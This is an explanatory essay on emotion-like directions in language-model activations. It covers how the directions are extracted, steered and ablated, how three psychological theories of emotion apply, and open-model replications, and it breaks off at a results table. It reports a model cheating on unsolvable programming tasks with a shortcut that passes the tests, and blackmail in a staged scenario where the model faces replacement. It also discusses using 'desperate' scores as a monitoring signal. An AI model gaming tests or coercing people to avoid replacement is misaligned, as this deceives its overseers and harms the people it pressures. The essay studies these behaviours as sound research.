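# What emotion-like directions in model activations represent, and how to test it

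## What an emotion direction is and what is in dispute

An emotion direction is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that goes with one emotion word, such as "desperate" or "calm". Much of the current debate about these patterns dates from April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write short stories about characters in that state, ran the stories back through the model, and identified the internal pattern characteristic of that emotion. They reported that adding the "desperate" pattern to the model's computation while it was running made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve. In an early, unreleased version of the model, adding this pattern also made blackmail more likely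 in a staged office scenario. Adding the "calm" pattern made both behaviors less common.

Similar patterns appear in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found them in two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found them in a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. There is little doubt that the patterns exist, but it is much less clear what they represent. The "desperate" pattern might record an evaluation of the situation, mark a manner of writing, or push the model toward certain actions. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in patterns like "desperate" as an early warning of misbehaviour. That warning would be unreliable if the pattern only follows the tone of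 the prose, because a model can cheat while writing calmly.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it passes the sequence through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models toward chosen values, describes how each layer reads from this list and writes back to it, so that the list carries whatever the model will use to choose its next token. Editing an activation therefore changes what the model does without retraining it.

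Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,608 numbers. A 100-token paragraph therefore produces 4,600 activations, or about 21 million numbers, none of them labelled. A single number rarely matches anything a person could name.

Researchers use directions to find something they can name in a model's activations. If an activation had only two numbers, you could draw it on squared paper as an arrow, with the first number giving the distance to the right and the second the distance upward. A direction is a heading on that paper, such as two squares right for every one up. Nobody can draw an activation with 4,608 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers estimate the direction for "desperate" by averaging the activations from stories about desperate characters and subtracting the average for stories about other emotions. Many papers call this direction an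 emotion vector.

An emotion direction belongs to a particular layer and stays fixed once estimated, while activations change from token to token and from layer to layer. Hollowell's main analysis uses layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model, to match the depth that Anthropic's researchers used.

### Three operations

Nearly every experiment on emotion directions combines three arithmetic operations. In what follows, h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1 (a unit vector). The worked example uses h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

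The reading score measures how far the activation points along the direction. It is the dot product of the two lists, computed by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

h · v = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.0

An activation at right angles to v scores zero, and one that points the opposite way scores below zero. A score of 2.0 is informative only when compared with the scores of other texts, or of other moments in the same text. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a plain-language account from a Stanford neuroscience group, compares the patterns to rulers. The comparison is a good one if readers remember that the ruler's markings come from the stories used to make it.

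Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. The multiple, α, sets the strength. With α = 5:

h + αv = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

The reading score rises by the amount added, from 2 to 7. A negative α pushes the other way. To keep the numbers round, this example uses a stronger push than usual, more than twice as long as the activation. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used pushes between 1 and 5 per cent of the activation's length.

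Removal, also called ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest:

h − (h · v)v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new reading score is (0.8 × 0.6) + (−0.6 × 0.8) = 0. The results need careful interpretation because the deletion also removes anything else the model encodes along the same direction, and because later layers can write the deleted part back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) dealt with the second problem in an 80-layer model by removing its direction at every layer, and ran the same procedure on a random direction for comparison.

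A reading score shows that information is present. Steering shows that extra activation along the direction is enough to change the output, and removal shows whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the direction. Information can be easy to read from directions whose removal has little effect. Khan and colleagues took eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models and trained a simple classifier to sort tweets into positive and negative from the eight reading scores alone. It was right about 89 per cent of the time for one model and 91 per cent for the other. When they removed all eight directions, the models' own accuracy at sorting tweets fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after a random removal of matched size. Either the models made little use of the information in those directions, or they also held it along other directions, and a high reading score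 is consistent with both.

### One scene, three readings

One of Anthropic's examples illustrates the dispute. The model had to write code for adding up a list of numbers, but the time limit was too short for any honest solution. Its first solution was correct but too slow, and further attempts failed. Its reasoning then identified a mathematical property shared by all the test cases, which allowed a shortcut that passes the tests but doesn't work for all lists. The researchers tracked the reading score for "desperate" throughout. It was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

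The argument is over what the curve is a curve of.

On the appraisal reading, the score records an evaluation. Psychologists use "appraisal" for the process of evaluating an event that determines which emotion, if any, a person has in response. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) lists some of the usual questions, such as whether the event is new, whether it bears on one's concerns, whether one can control it, and who caused it. In the programming scene, a high "desperate" score would mean roughly that the goal matters, the attempts are failing, and hardly any options remain. If this reading is right, the score should rise even when the failures are recorded in neutral terms such as "test 4 failed", and it should drop when a way out appears, honest or not.

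Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model moves from the situation of an agent with narrowing options to that of an agent with a path, and that the "desperate" direction picks this up because people describe such situations in emotional language. On her account, the underlying representation is situational and need not be emotional. This is close to the appraisal reading, but an appraisal must also rate the narrowing of options as bad for some goal.

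Under the style reading, which is more deflationary, a high "desperate" score means that the coming text is likely to sound desperate. Human writing is full of people whose prose tends to become frantic as their plans keep failing, so a system trained to predict it would benefit from a signal that frantic prose is likely. Steering would then produce capital letters and pleading without changing the model's choice of code. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, concedes a broader objection of this sort, that features carrying the meaning of emotion words can influence what a model generates precisely because the model uses them to predict text. Peiris raises a similar worry about safety measures, that steering toward "calm" may change the register of the output without changing whatever drives the behaviour.

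According to the driver reading, activation along "desperate" helps cause the cheating, so with the same task and the same failures, a higher score makes the shortcut more likely. This claim is about which code the model submits, not how it words its output. Anthropic's main evidence is that steering toward "desperate" raised the rate of cheating, in some cases with no emotional language in the output.

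The appraisal, driver and style readings are not mutually exclusive. A thermostat registers the temperature and also switches on the heating, and in animals an emotion may well work the same way. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a survey of species from flies to humans, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs (2026) counts this double role among the features of emotions. He borrows a term from philosophy, "pushmi-pullyou representation", for a state that represents both the situation that caused it and the action to take. If the "desperate" direction were such a representation, the appraisal and driver readings would both be true. The style reading could be true as well, since one signal might affect both the wording and the code.

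It is just as possible that the direction tracks the model's situation without influencing its behavior. Peiris takes this view of the programming scene, where she thinks the same change in the situation causes both the "desperate" score and the eventual cheat. Or the direction could influence behavior without tracking the situation well. For example, artificially increasing it might make the model reckless, even though in ordinary use it rises with any mention of a deadline, whether or not a goal is in danger. Each reading therefore needs its own test, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. Evidence can rule out an "only" claim, such as the claim that the direction is only a matter of style, and much of the disagreement is about claims of that form.

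### Concept, functional state and feeling

Another open question is whose desperation the "desperate" direction represents. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced. The direction first became active while the model was processing anguished emails from a company executive, and only later while it was writing its own reply. Anthropic describes emotion directions as mainly "local", meaning that they encode whichever emotion matters most for the current or upcoming text, which in a story may be a character's.

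It is therefore important to distinguish between having the concept of fear, being in a state that works like fear, and feeling afraid, since the word "emotion" can refer to any of these. Adolphs illustrates the difference with S.M., a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. She could describe fear well, including what causes it and how frightened people behave. But she did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant, and she handled snakes and spiders without alarm. She had the concept of fear but largely lacked the state, and she seemed to lack the conscious experience too. Adolphs remarks that her concept of fear was "just what a large language model would also have".

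*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) makes the same distinction with more everyday examples. Thinking that a friend is upset is different from being upset, and an actor can keep track of an injured character's pain without being in pain. Anthropic's researchers built their directions from stories about characters, so the directions capture at least the concept of each emotion. Goldenberg and Gross think the study establishes no more than that. They argue that in human brains the same emotion goes with different patterns of activity in different people and on different occasions, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned word meaning than an emotion. This view of the brain is contested. Adolphs holds nearly the opposite, that emotion states have dedicated circuits below the cortex, while emotion concepts depend on the cortex and its widely distributed activity. If he is right,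 a direction's consistency is not evidence that it represents only a concept.

A functional state is a state defined by its causes and effects. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares it to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves things, though nobody supposes that the laptop experiences remembering. The idea predates language models. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) imagine alien scientists with no concept of conscious experience trying to explain how people and animals behave. The aliens would still need to posit internal states that control behaviour at a level between reflex and deliberation, and some of those states would roughly correspond to emotions.

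People disagree about how much of an emotion's usual role a state must play before it counts as a functional emotion. Anthropic defines "functional emotions" as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after human emotions", driven by representations of emotion concepts. This definition is fairly easy to meet. Goldenberg and Gross want evidence that attention, decision speed and motivation change together. Williams notes that in the full paper, Anthropic first presents its results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts, then immediately says it is still useful to speak of functional emotions.

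Even a strong result for the driver reading would not settle this, because concepts can drive action too. Williams's actor, for example, limps without being in pain. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings shape the performance.

Anthropic states that its findings do not show whether language models feel anything. None of the three operations could show this, because they all concern only what a direction responds to and what it changes. Williams explains why the functional question is still worth asking separately. On a widely held view, a being has interests that others must take into account if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Having states that function as pleasure and displeasure would then be necessary but not sufficient for that kind of moral standing.

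## What three theories of emotion predict about a model

To judge whether a direction works like an emotion, we need an account of how emotions work in people, but psychologists have never agreed on one. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, a review of brain-imaging research, cites an earlier survey of 92 definitions of emotion and nine sceptical statements about the concept. Three theories are useful for testing a language model because they differ on how much the instances of one emotion have in common and on what has to change before the emotion changes, both of which a researcher can measure in activations.

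### Basic emotion theory

In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, the psychologist Paul Ekman (1992) argues that people have a small number of separate emotions, and that each evolved because it helped our ancestors deal with a recurring problem such as danger or loss. He makes the case for anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, and describes his view as more of a research agenda than a theory. He had once believed that people learn what facial expressions mean and that the meanings differ between cultures, but he changed his mind after he and others found that certain expressions appeared to be universal.

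In Ekman's theory, each basic emotion is a family of related states that share a theme and vary in other ways. Ekman and Wallace Friesen catalogued more than 60 facial expressions of anger. In all of them, the brows come down and together, the upper eyelid rises and a muscle in the lips tightens. Other movements vary, perhaps with what provoked the anger and whether the person is holding it back. Ekman expects every instance of an emotion to include its theme, which is a much stronger claim than that most cases of anger look alike.

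He lists nine characteristics of basic emotions, including that they start quickly, follow an automatic appraisal, have typical causes, and produce coordinated changes in the face and body. He also thinks each emotion must have its own pattern of brain activity, found in no other kind of mental activity, because something has to organise the changes in expression, memory and expectation. He admits that he is "reaching far beyond the data" on this point.

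Ekman's best evidence is that people in literate and preliterate cultures largely agree on which facial expressions show anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust. He and Robert Levenson also measured bodily changes, such as shifts in blood flow, and found different patterns for anger, fear and disgust. More blood went to the hands in anger, which would suit fighting, and to the large muscles in fear, which would suit running away. They later found the same patterns among the Minangkabau of West Sumatra. They found no distinctive pattern for enjoyment or surprise, and Ekman's explanation is that neither calls for a particular movement.

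The problem is that real instances of an emotion vary widely. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) reports that most research on faces used posed or acted expressions, with little on spontaneous ones. It also reports that researchers have found no bodily pattern common to all anger, although narrower kinds, such as anger that makes a person withdraw, do seem to have one. Animals' responses vary too. A frightened rat may freeze, avoid a place or attack, depending on the circumstances, and different brain circuits control these responses. Even the circuit for fighting off a cat differs from the one for fighting off another rat.

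A basic emotion theorist can treat all of this as variation around a theme. Ekman and Daniel Cordaro's later statement of the theory, *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011), describes emotions as both preprogrammed and shaped by life experience. But the more variation the theory allows, the harder it is to say what would count against it. Barrett and Lida raise this problem in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, asking how much variation such a view can allow before it fails.

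### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person evaluates an event. If two people lose the same job, one may blame the manager and feel angry, while the other had been hoping for an excuse to leave and feels relieved. Richard Lazarus proposed that each emotion has a "core relational theme" that sums up what the situation means for the person, such as facing an immediate danger or suffering an irrevocable loss. In Nancy Stein and Tom Trabasso's account, a sad person has failed to reach or keep a goal, an angry person has lost one because of somebody's action, and a frightened person expects to fail.

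Klaus Scherer and Phoebe Ellsworth break the evaluation into separate questions about things such as novelty and control. This makes the theory easier to test, because an experimenter can try to change one answer at a time.

In the 1960s, Lazarus and his colleagues did something like this by showing people the same film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks. Viewers' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, was lower when the narrator played down the pain or described the rite with an anthropologist's detachment than when the narrator dwelt on the suffering. Research across cultures also fits the theory. Jerry Boucher found that losing someone important leads to sadness in many cultures, perhaps all, though cultures differ in who counts as important. The causes of sadness share a meaning for the person, though their outward details vary.

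The main objection is that appraisals may not cause emotions. Barrett (2017), in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion*, distinguishes two kinds of appraisal theory. Lazarus and Scherer treat appraisals as mental processes that produce emotions, while Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony treat them only as descriptions of what an emotional experience is like. If a frightened person reports that the situation feels out of control, that feeling may have caused the fear or may just be part of it. Asking people to recall and rate their emotions can't show which is true. The film experiment is better at this, because the experimenters tried to change the evaluation and then observed whether arousal changed.

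Ekman also worried that people who describe their emotional lives dispassionately in questionnaires and interviews may give idealised or stereotyped accounts. This matters even more for a language model, because it learned about emotion largely from what people wrote. Its "desperate" direction might reflect a stock plot in which a deadline and a few failures lead to desperation, even if the current task doesn't fit that plot.

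### The theory of constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist, argues that the same general process produces emotions, perceptions and memories, and rejects the idea that each emotion has its own mechanism. On her theory, the brain constantly predicts what is about to happen and what the body will need by drawing on past events that resemble the present one in some useful way. It groups these events temporarily, and the grouping guides action and gives meaning to incoming sensations. If the person has learned to think of those events as fear, the result is an instance of fear.

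The brain builds each instance of an emotion for a particular situation, so instances of the same emotion can differ in almost every respect. An angry person may want to remove an obstacle, punish someone or look powerful enough to avoid a fight. They may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and may even find the anger pleasant. Barrett and Lida suggest that fear of starving in the woods, fear on a rollercoaster and fear of a bee sting may each have their own typical pattern. Instances of the same emotion share something more abstract, such as the goal they serve in a given situation, and even this varies.

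On this view, the average instance of fear is a fiction. Barrett and Lida compare it to the average American household, which had 2.53 people in 2020. They think instances of fear vary with the situation and with the concepts a person has learned, largely from other people and through language, so they should also vary between cultures.

Some of the evidence comes from studies in which people sort photographs of facial expressions into piles. Americans tend to reproduce the categories Western researchers use, and people from remote societies do so less. Van Heijst and colleagues also describe a less favourable result. American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in other languages but not in English, and supplying the names didn't help them learn. This is some evidence against a theory that gives words a large role in learning emotions, though one experiment on adults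 is weak evidence about how children learn.

A broader weakness is that researchers can't yet observe a brain constructing an emotion. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* notes that supporters have therefore relied on studies of what emotion words mean. Another review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that the theory puts too much weight on sensing the body. It sets out Edmund Rolls's rival account, in which rewards and punishments produce emotions. The emphasis on the body also makes the theory hard to apply to a language model, which has no heart rate or blood sugar to regulate, though Barrett's claims about how categories work are easier to apply.

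### Whether the theories can be combined

Van Heijst and colleagues (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2025) tried to reconcile the theories of basic and constructed emotion using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: how it works, how it develops, what it is for and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theories mostly address how emotion evolved, while Barrett's theory mostly addresses the mechanism behind feeling. If so, the theories explain different things. The two sides already roughly agree that the function of emotions is to help an animal respond well to its circumstances.

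Barrett, Atzil and 14 colleagues (2025) rejected the offer in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*. They argue that dividing emotion into physical states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory. They also say the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable", start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

*Beyond right and wrong*, the reply by van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), defines its terms more carefully. An emotion is the body's regulatory response to an outside event, and a feeling is the mental representation of the bodily changes. For example, people smile with many different feelings, yet drawing back the lips in aggressive encounters seems to signal submission or appeasement in several primate species, including humans. Barrett's approach might explain the variety of feelings, while the basic approach explains what the movement does.

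That division may suit research on apes, but it doesn't help much with language models, because both of its terms refer to a body. Barrett and colleagues' remark about methods is more useful. A researcher who believes that all instances of fear share a core will naturally average them to find it, while one who believes that they differ in structured ways has to keep them separate. Anthropic's method averages instances, so the fact that it produces a direction for each emotion can't be evidence against the view that instances of an emotion differ in structured ways.

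### Predictions for activations

Ekman, Lazarus and Barrett developed their theories to explain emotion in people and other animals. Most rows of the table below therefore extend a claim about people to a model's activations, and the last column marks those rows as inferred.

| Theory | What should happen in the model | What would count against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion | Every clear instance of fear shares a pattern that other text lacks | Clear instances of fear that lack the pattern | Inferred from Ekman |
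| Basic emotion | Steering toward fear changes wording, expectations and choices together | Steering changes the wording and nothing else | Inferred from Ekman |
| Appraisal | The reading score changes when the evaluation changes and the event stays the same | The score follows the event whatever it means for the goal | Inferred from Lazarus and Scherer |
| Appraisal | Very different events with the same evaluation get similar scores | The scores follow the subject matter | Inferred from Lazarus |
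| Appraisal, causal version | Changing the model's representation of control changes its "fear" score | The "fear" score stays the same | Inferred from Scherer |
| Constructed emotion | Fear has different activation patterns in different contexts | Nearly the same pattern in every context | Goldenberg and Gross, for emotion in general |
| Constructed emotion | Models that learned different emotion concepts group instances differently | The same grouping whatever the training text | Inferred from Barrett and Lida |

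A prediction may fail because the theory is wrong or because the direction was badly chosen. Testing the appraisal predictions also requires scenes that change the meaning of an event without changing the emotional wording, and these are hard to write.

Basic emotion theory, if true of a model, would support the appraisal, style and driver readings together, so the theories don't correspond one to one with the readings. In Ekman's account, an automatic appraisal sets off the emotion, which then shows in the face and prepares the body to act. A model that fit only the style reading would write frantic prose while everything else stayed the same. The closest human parallel is a posed expression, since Ekman expects facial expressions to go with distinctive brain activity only when they are spontaneous.

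Appraisal theory can hold even if the appraisal reading fails. For Scherer, the evaluation comes first and the emotion follows. A model might represent lack of control along one direction and blame along another, with "desperate" as a later product of both. The "desperate" direction would then carry information about the evaluation, but the model would make that evaluation elsewhere. The reverse is also possible, since on Clore and Ortony's version "desperate" could accurately describe how the model represents its situation and still cause nothing.

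The theory of constructed emotion makes the readings harder to separate, because the category the brain assembles already includes an evaluation and a plan for action. Barrett and Lida argue that preparing to act gives rise to the experience, whereas most people would assume that the experience comes first. On their account, it would not be very surprising if steering changed the code a model writes before it changed the tone of its prose.

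### The variability objection

Goldenberg and Gross argue that the brain builds each emotion anew through appraisal. They therefore object to treating a consistent pattern as evidence of a distinct emotional state, and think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned word meaning than an emotion. Their view depends on how much human emotions vary.

The claim about human brains is disputed. Goldenberg and Gross rely on a 2012 meta-analysis by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, which pooled hundreds of imaging studies and found no consistent, specific link between emotion categories and separate brain regions. But van Heijst and colleagues point to two other meta-analyses, by Vytal and Hamann (2009) and by Kirby and Robinson (2017), which found distinct regional patterns for different emotions, though the regions overlapped. The two sides based their conclusions partly on the same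 studies. Basic emotion theorists have stopped looking for a single region for each emotion.

A direction in a model is a pattern across thousands of numbers, so activity in a brain region is a poor comparison for it. Studies that use machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity for each emotion are a closer match. Barrett and Lida say that these patterns vary substantially between studies, and that the pattern that best summarises a group of people need not occur in any of them. That is evidence for Goldenberg and Gross's side, but some of the variation may come from comparing different people and different laboratories. An emotion direction comes from a single network whose weights don't change between stories. The fairest comparison would be between that network and one person who is afraid on many occasions, or between many separately trained models and many people.

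Even if human fear is as variable as Goldenberg and Gross believe, their conclusion also depends on the assumption that concepts of emotion are consistent. Yet most of the imaging studies, according to van Heijst and colleagues, measured how people perceive emotion, for example in photographs of faces. People need the concept of fear to recognise it in a photograph, but they don't need to be afraid. One of the papers Goldenberg and Gross cite is about how the brain represents emotion words, and according to its title, these representations are widely distributed. If human concepts of emotion are also variable, a consistent vector doesn't look much like a human concept either.

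Borrowing Barrett's evidence without the rest of her theory is also a problem, because she holds that concepts produce emotions. A person who uses the concept of fear to make sense of the present situation and prepare for action is thereby having an instance of fear. Showing that the "fear" direction is a learned concept would then leave open whether the model applies it to its own situation or only uses it to describe characters. A constructionist could still refuse to call the result an emotion because a model has no body to regulate, but that objection has nothing to do with variability.

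Goldenberg and Gross say that an emotion doesn't need a biological substrate. They accept that a group of people can be collectively afraid, provided the fear changes how the group attends and decides, and they ask that an emotion in a model similarly reorganise how it processes information. I don't see why a system that met this standard should fail because its internal patterns were too regular. I read their objection as a demand for evidence that the model responds flexibly to what a situation means. Researchers can test that directly by changing the evaluation of an event while holding the event fixed.

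### What an average hides

The objection also rests on the mistaken assumption that Anthropic's "fear" vector shows that instances of fear in the model are alike. Averaging any set of activations gives one vector, however different the activations were.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation has two numbers, and that a researcher has four fear stories. From each story's activation, the researcher subtracts the average for stories about other emotions. Here are two possible results:

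Similar instances: (2, 2), (2, 2), (1.8, 2.2), (2.2, 1.8)

Different instances: (4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (0, 4)

The average is (2, 2) in both cases. Scaling it to length 1 gives the direction v = (0.71, 0.71). In the second set, none of the stories is near the average. Two might be about physical danger and two about rejection, and the "fear" direction would point halfway between the two groups.

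Reading scores don't reveal the problem. Each story's score is 0.71 times the sum of its two numbers, and the sum is always 4, so all eight stories score about 2.8. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that "fear" was equally present in every story and might well take this as evidence of a common core.

Comparing the stories with one another does reveal it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths:

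cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Every pair in the first set has a similarity of at least 0.98. In the second set, a story about danger and a story about rejection have a similarity of 0.

Real stories need one more precaution. A story about a bee sting differs from a story about a rollercoaster because one of them mentions bees, and this difference has nothing to do with fear. So for each context c, a researcher can write matched stories in which the character is calm, and subtract those:

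d(c) = average of fear stories in c − average of calm stories in c

The bees contribute to both averages, so their effect mostly cancels out. This leaves a "fear" direction for that context, which the researcher can compare with the directions for other contexts.

The result also depends on how precisely each direction has been measured. With thousands of numbers in each activation and only a few dozen stories, two estimates of the same direction may differ quite a lot by chance. To check this, the researcher can split the stories for each context into two halves, estimate the direction from each half and take the cosine similarity of the two estimates, r. If all the comparisons use samples of this size, an approximate correction for chance is:

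corrected similarity = cos(d(a), d(b)) ÷ √(r(a) × r(b))

Suppose the fear directions for bee stings and rollercoasters have a similarity of 0.45. If the reliability r is 0.5 for both contexts, the corrected similarity is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, so the two directions are nearly the same and the raw figure was low because of noisy measurement. If r is 0.9 for both, the corrected similarity is 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5, so the fear directions do differ between the two contexts.

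A middling similarity, such as 0.5, won't distinguish between Ekman's and Barrett's theories, because Ekman's theme with variations would produce one too. Exceptions are more informative because Ekman's claim covers every instance. A single context would count against it if readers agreed that the character was afraid but the common "fear" pattern was no stronger than in the matched calm stories. Barrett's theory allows for such cases, but a corrected similarity that stayed close to 1 across bee stings, rollercoasters, hunger and rejection would count against it.

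None of these results would show whether the direction is a concept or a functional state, because a model that had only learned to use the word "afraid" well would also need to track how its meaning shifts slightly between a rollercoaster and a bee sting.

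## Extracting a direction and checking what got mixed in

An emotion direction is an average over stories, so it includes anything stories about one emotion share and other stories lack. For "desperate", that might include danger, failing plans, short sentences and pounding hearts. Anthropic released neither its stories nor its code, and most of the evidence about what the average includes comes from researchers who rebuilt the method on models anyone can download. Hollowell followed the original method most closely, reusing every setting Anthropic had disclosed.

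### The procedure

To get labelled stories for extracting the directions, Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all, without naming the emotion. Every emotion gets the same topics, so the "desperate" direction can't pick up a topic just because it comes up more often in desperate stories. Hollowell then read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. The main risk at this step is that the stories rely on stereotypes. If Claude usually writes desperate characters in breathless prose, the direction will include breathlessness, and adding more stories will only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

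The researcher then runs each story through the model and records the activations. Hollowell averaged them over every token from the fiftieth onward, since the emotion may not be apparent in the opening words. Averaging over a whole passage emphasises features that persist through it, such as tone. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, recorded activations only at the last token. These are closer to what the model uses to predict the next word, but one token is a small sample of a story.

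Next come the averaging and the subtraction, where M is the mean over all the emotions:

direction(e) = mean(e) − M

Khan and colleagues subtracted the mean of the other emotions instead of the mean of all of them. This makes the vector slightly longer, by a factor of n ÷ (n − 1) for n emotions, but doesn't change its direction. The choice of emotions matters much more, because each direction represents how one emotion differs from the others chosen.

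What remains may still contain patterns that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce them, Hollowell had Claude write 500 neutral dialogues and found the principal components of the activations on them, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. Following Anthropic, Hollowell took enough components to account for half the variation and removed them from every emotion direction.

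Cleaning can make a large difference. Khan and colleagues tested how well each direction picked out new texts with its emotion. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the emotion gets a higher reading score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Cleaning raised the average from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller of their two Qwen models. At the layer they used, a single component accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in neutral text, and cleaning removed only that component.

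Cleaning can also remove useful information. Khan and colleagues' tweet classifiers did slightly worse with the cleaned directions. A more basic limit is that the procedure removes only what varies in neutral text. Hollowell screened the neutral dialogues for emotional content, so they presumably contain little agitated prose, and the cleaning would leave an agitated tone in the directions.

Finally, the researcher has to choose a layer. In Gemma 2 27B, the choice hardly matters between layers 27 and 34, because the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions is nearly identical throughout. It matters more in some other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, from ETH Zurich, found that the valence pattern in Gemma-4-E4B was strongest about a third of the way through the model. With one of the paper's two sets of stories, the pattern had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42. Anyone who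 went straight to two-thirds depth, as Anthropic did, might have concluded that the model had no such pattern. Trying every layer and reporting only the best one tends to overstate the pattern, because some of the best result will be luck.

Jeong measured how much these details matter. For each model, Jeong calculated the similarity between every pair of 21 emotions, then compared how the pairs ranked in different models. The rankings agreed well across five model families processed in the same way, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong then kept the model the same and changed the method, recording activations while the model wrote stories instead of reading them. The correlation between the two methods was 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.09 for Mistral 7B. Changing settings within the writing method, such as the number of stories and the layer, left almost no agreement (0.02 to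 0.03). Two papers can therefore report different results for "desperate" even if their models represent it in the same way.

### A direction with two ingredients

An invented example shows how the mixing happens. Suppose that each activation has three numbers, which stand for threat, agitated tone and setting. The averages for two sets of stories are:

desperate: (4, 3, 2)

calm: (0, 1, 2)

The pooled mean is (2, 2, 2), and subtracting it from the "desperate" average gives the direction:

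(4, 3, 2) − (2, 2, 2) = (2, 1, 0)

The setting cancels out because it is the same in both sets of stories. Threat and agitated tone remain because the desperate stories have more of both. The direction's length is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, so its cosine similarity is 2 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 0.89 with threat and 1 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 0.45 with agitated tone. Calling it a threat direction would be mostly right, but it also includes agitated tone.

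Reading scores can't separate threat from agitated tone. A level-headed account of grave danger, at (4, 1, 2), and a frantic account of a smaller danger, at (2, 5, 2), both score 4.0 along this direction. Steering has the same problem because it adds one unit of agitated tone for every two units of threat. If the model then cheats more often, either the threat or the tone could be responsible.

The choice of comparison emotions changes the mixture. Suppose the researcher adds stories about excitement, which are agitated but not threatening, with an average of (0, 3, 2). The pooled mean becomes (1.33, 2.33, 2), and the "desperate" direction becomes (2.67, 0.67, 0). Its cosine similarity rises to 0.97 with threat and falls to 0.24 with tone. Anthropic's list includes pleasant but agitated emotions such as "ecstatic", which should help in the same way. But a real activation has no number labelled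 "tone", so the researcher can't directly see how much tone remains. To find out, the researcher needs new texts in which threat and tone vary separately, for example ones where the model describes the same danger calmly.

### What the directions pick out in ordinary text

To check whether a direction represents anything besides its emotion, researchers can measure how active it is on text that wasn't written for this purpose. Anthropic did this with a large collection of documents and reported that each direction was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Hollowell repeated the check with 47,274 documents, and the results were less clear-cut.

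For "desperate" and "surprised", most of the highest-scoring passages had no relevant emotional content. The scores peaked on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", or on citations, and both directions scored highly on a patent for a combustion engine. Across all 171 emotions, 53 per cent of directions scored highest on a number, punctuation mark, space or function word such as "the". Looking only at extreme scores accounts for part of this, since random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66 per cent).

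The fear directions had a different problem, which is that many of them scored highest on the same passages. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear directions and found only 72 different passages among the 320. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell writes that at the extremes these directions behave like "a single racing-heart detector". Writers use a racing heart to portray fear, so the overlap seems to come from a stock detail in the stories, which may have little to do with how the model evaluates a danger.

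The directions still carry information about emotion. Each scored at least one standard deviation higher on its own stories than on ordinary text. They also respond to more than the emotion word. Among the highest-scoring documents, 148 contained that word, but the score peaked on it in only nine. For monitoring, a raised average over a passage is more informative than a single spike in "desperate", which is weak evidence of anything.

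### Replications in open models

The replications mostly tested how the emotion directions are arranged relative to one another. The researchers treated each direction as a point and found the line along which the points vary most, which is the first principal component. They found the second component in the same way, at right angles to the first. Then they correlated each emotion's position on these lines with people's ratings of the emotion words for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense). A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

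| Model | Stories per emotion | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
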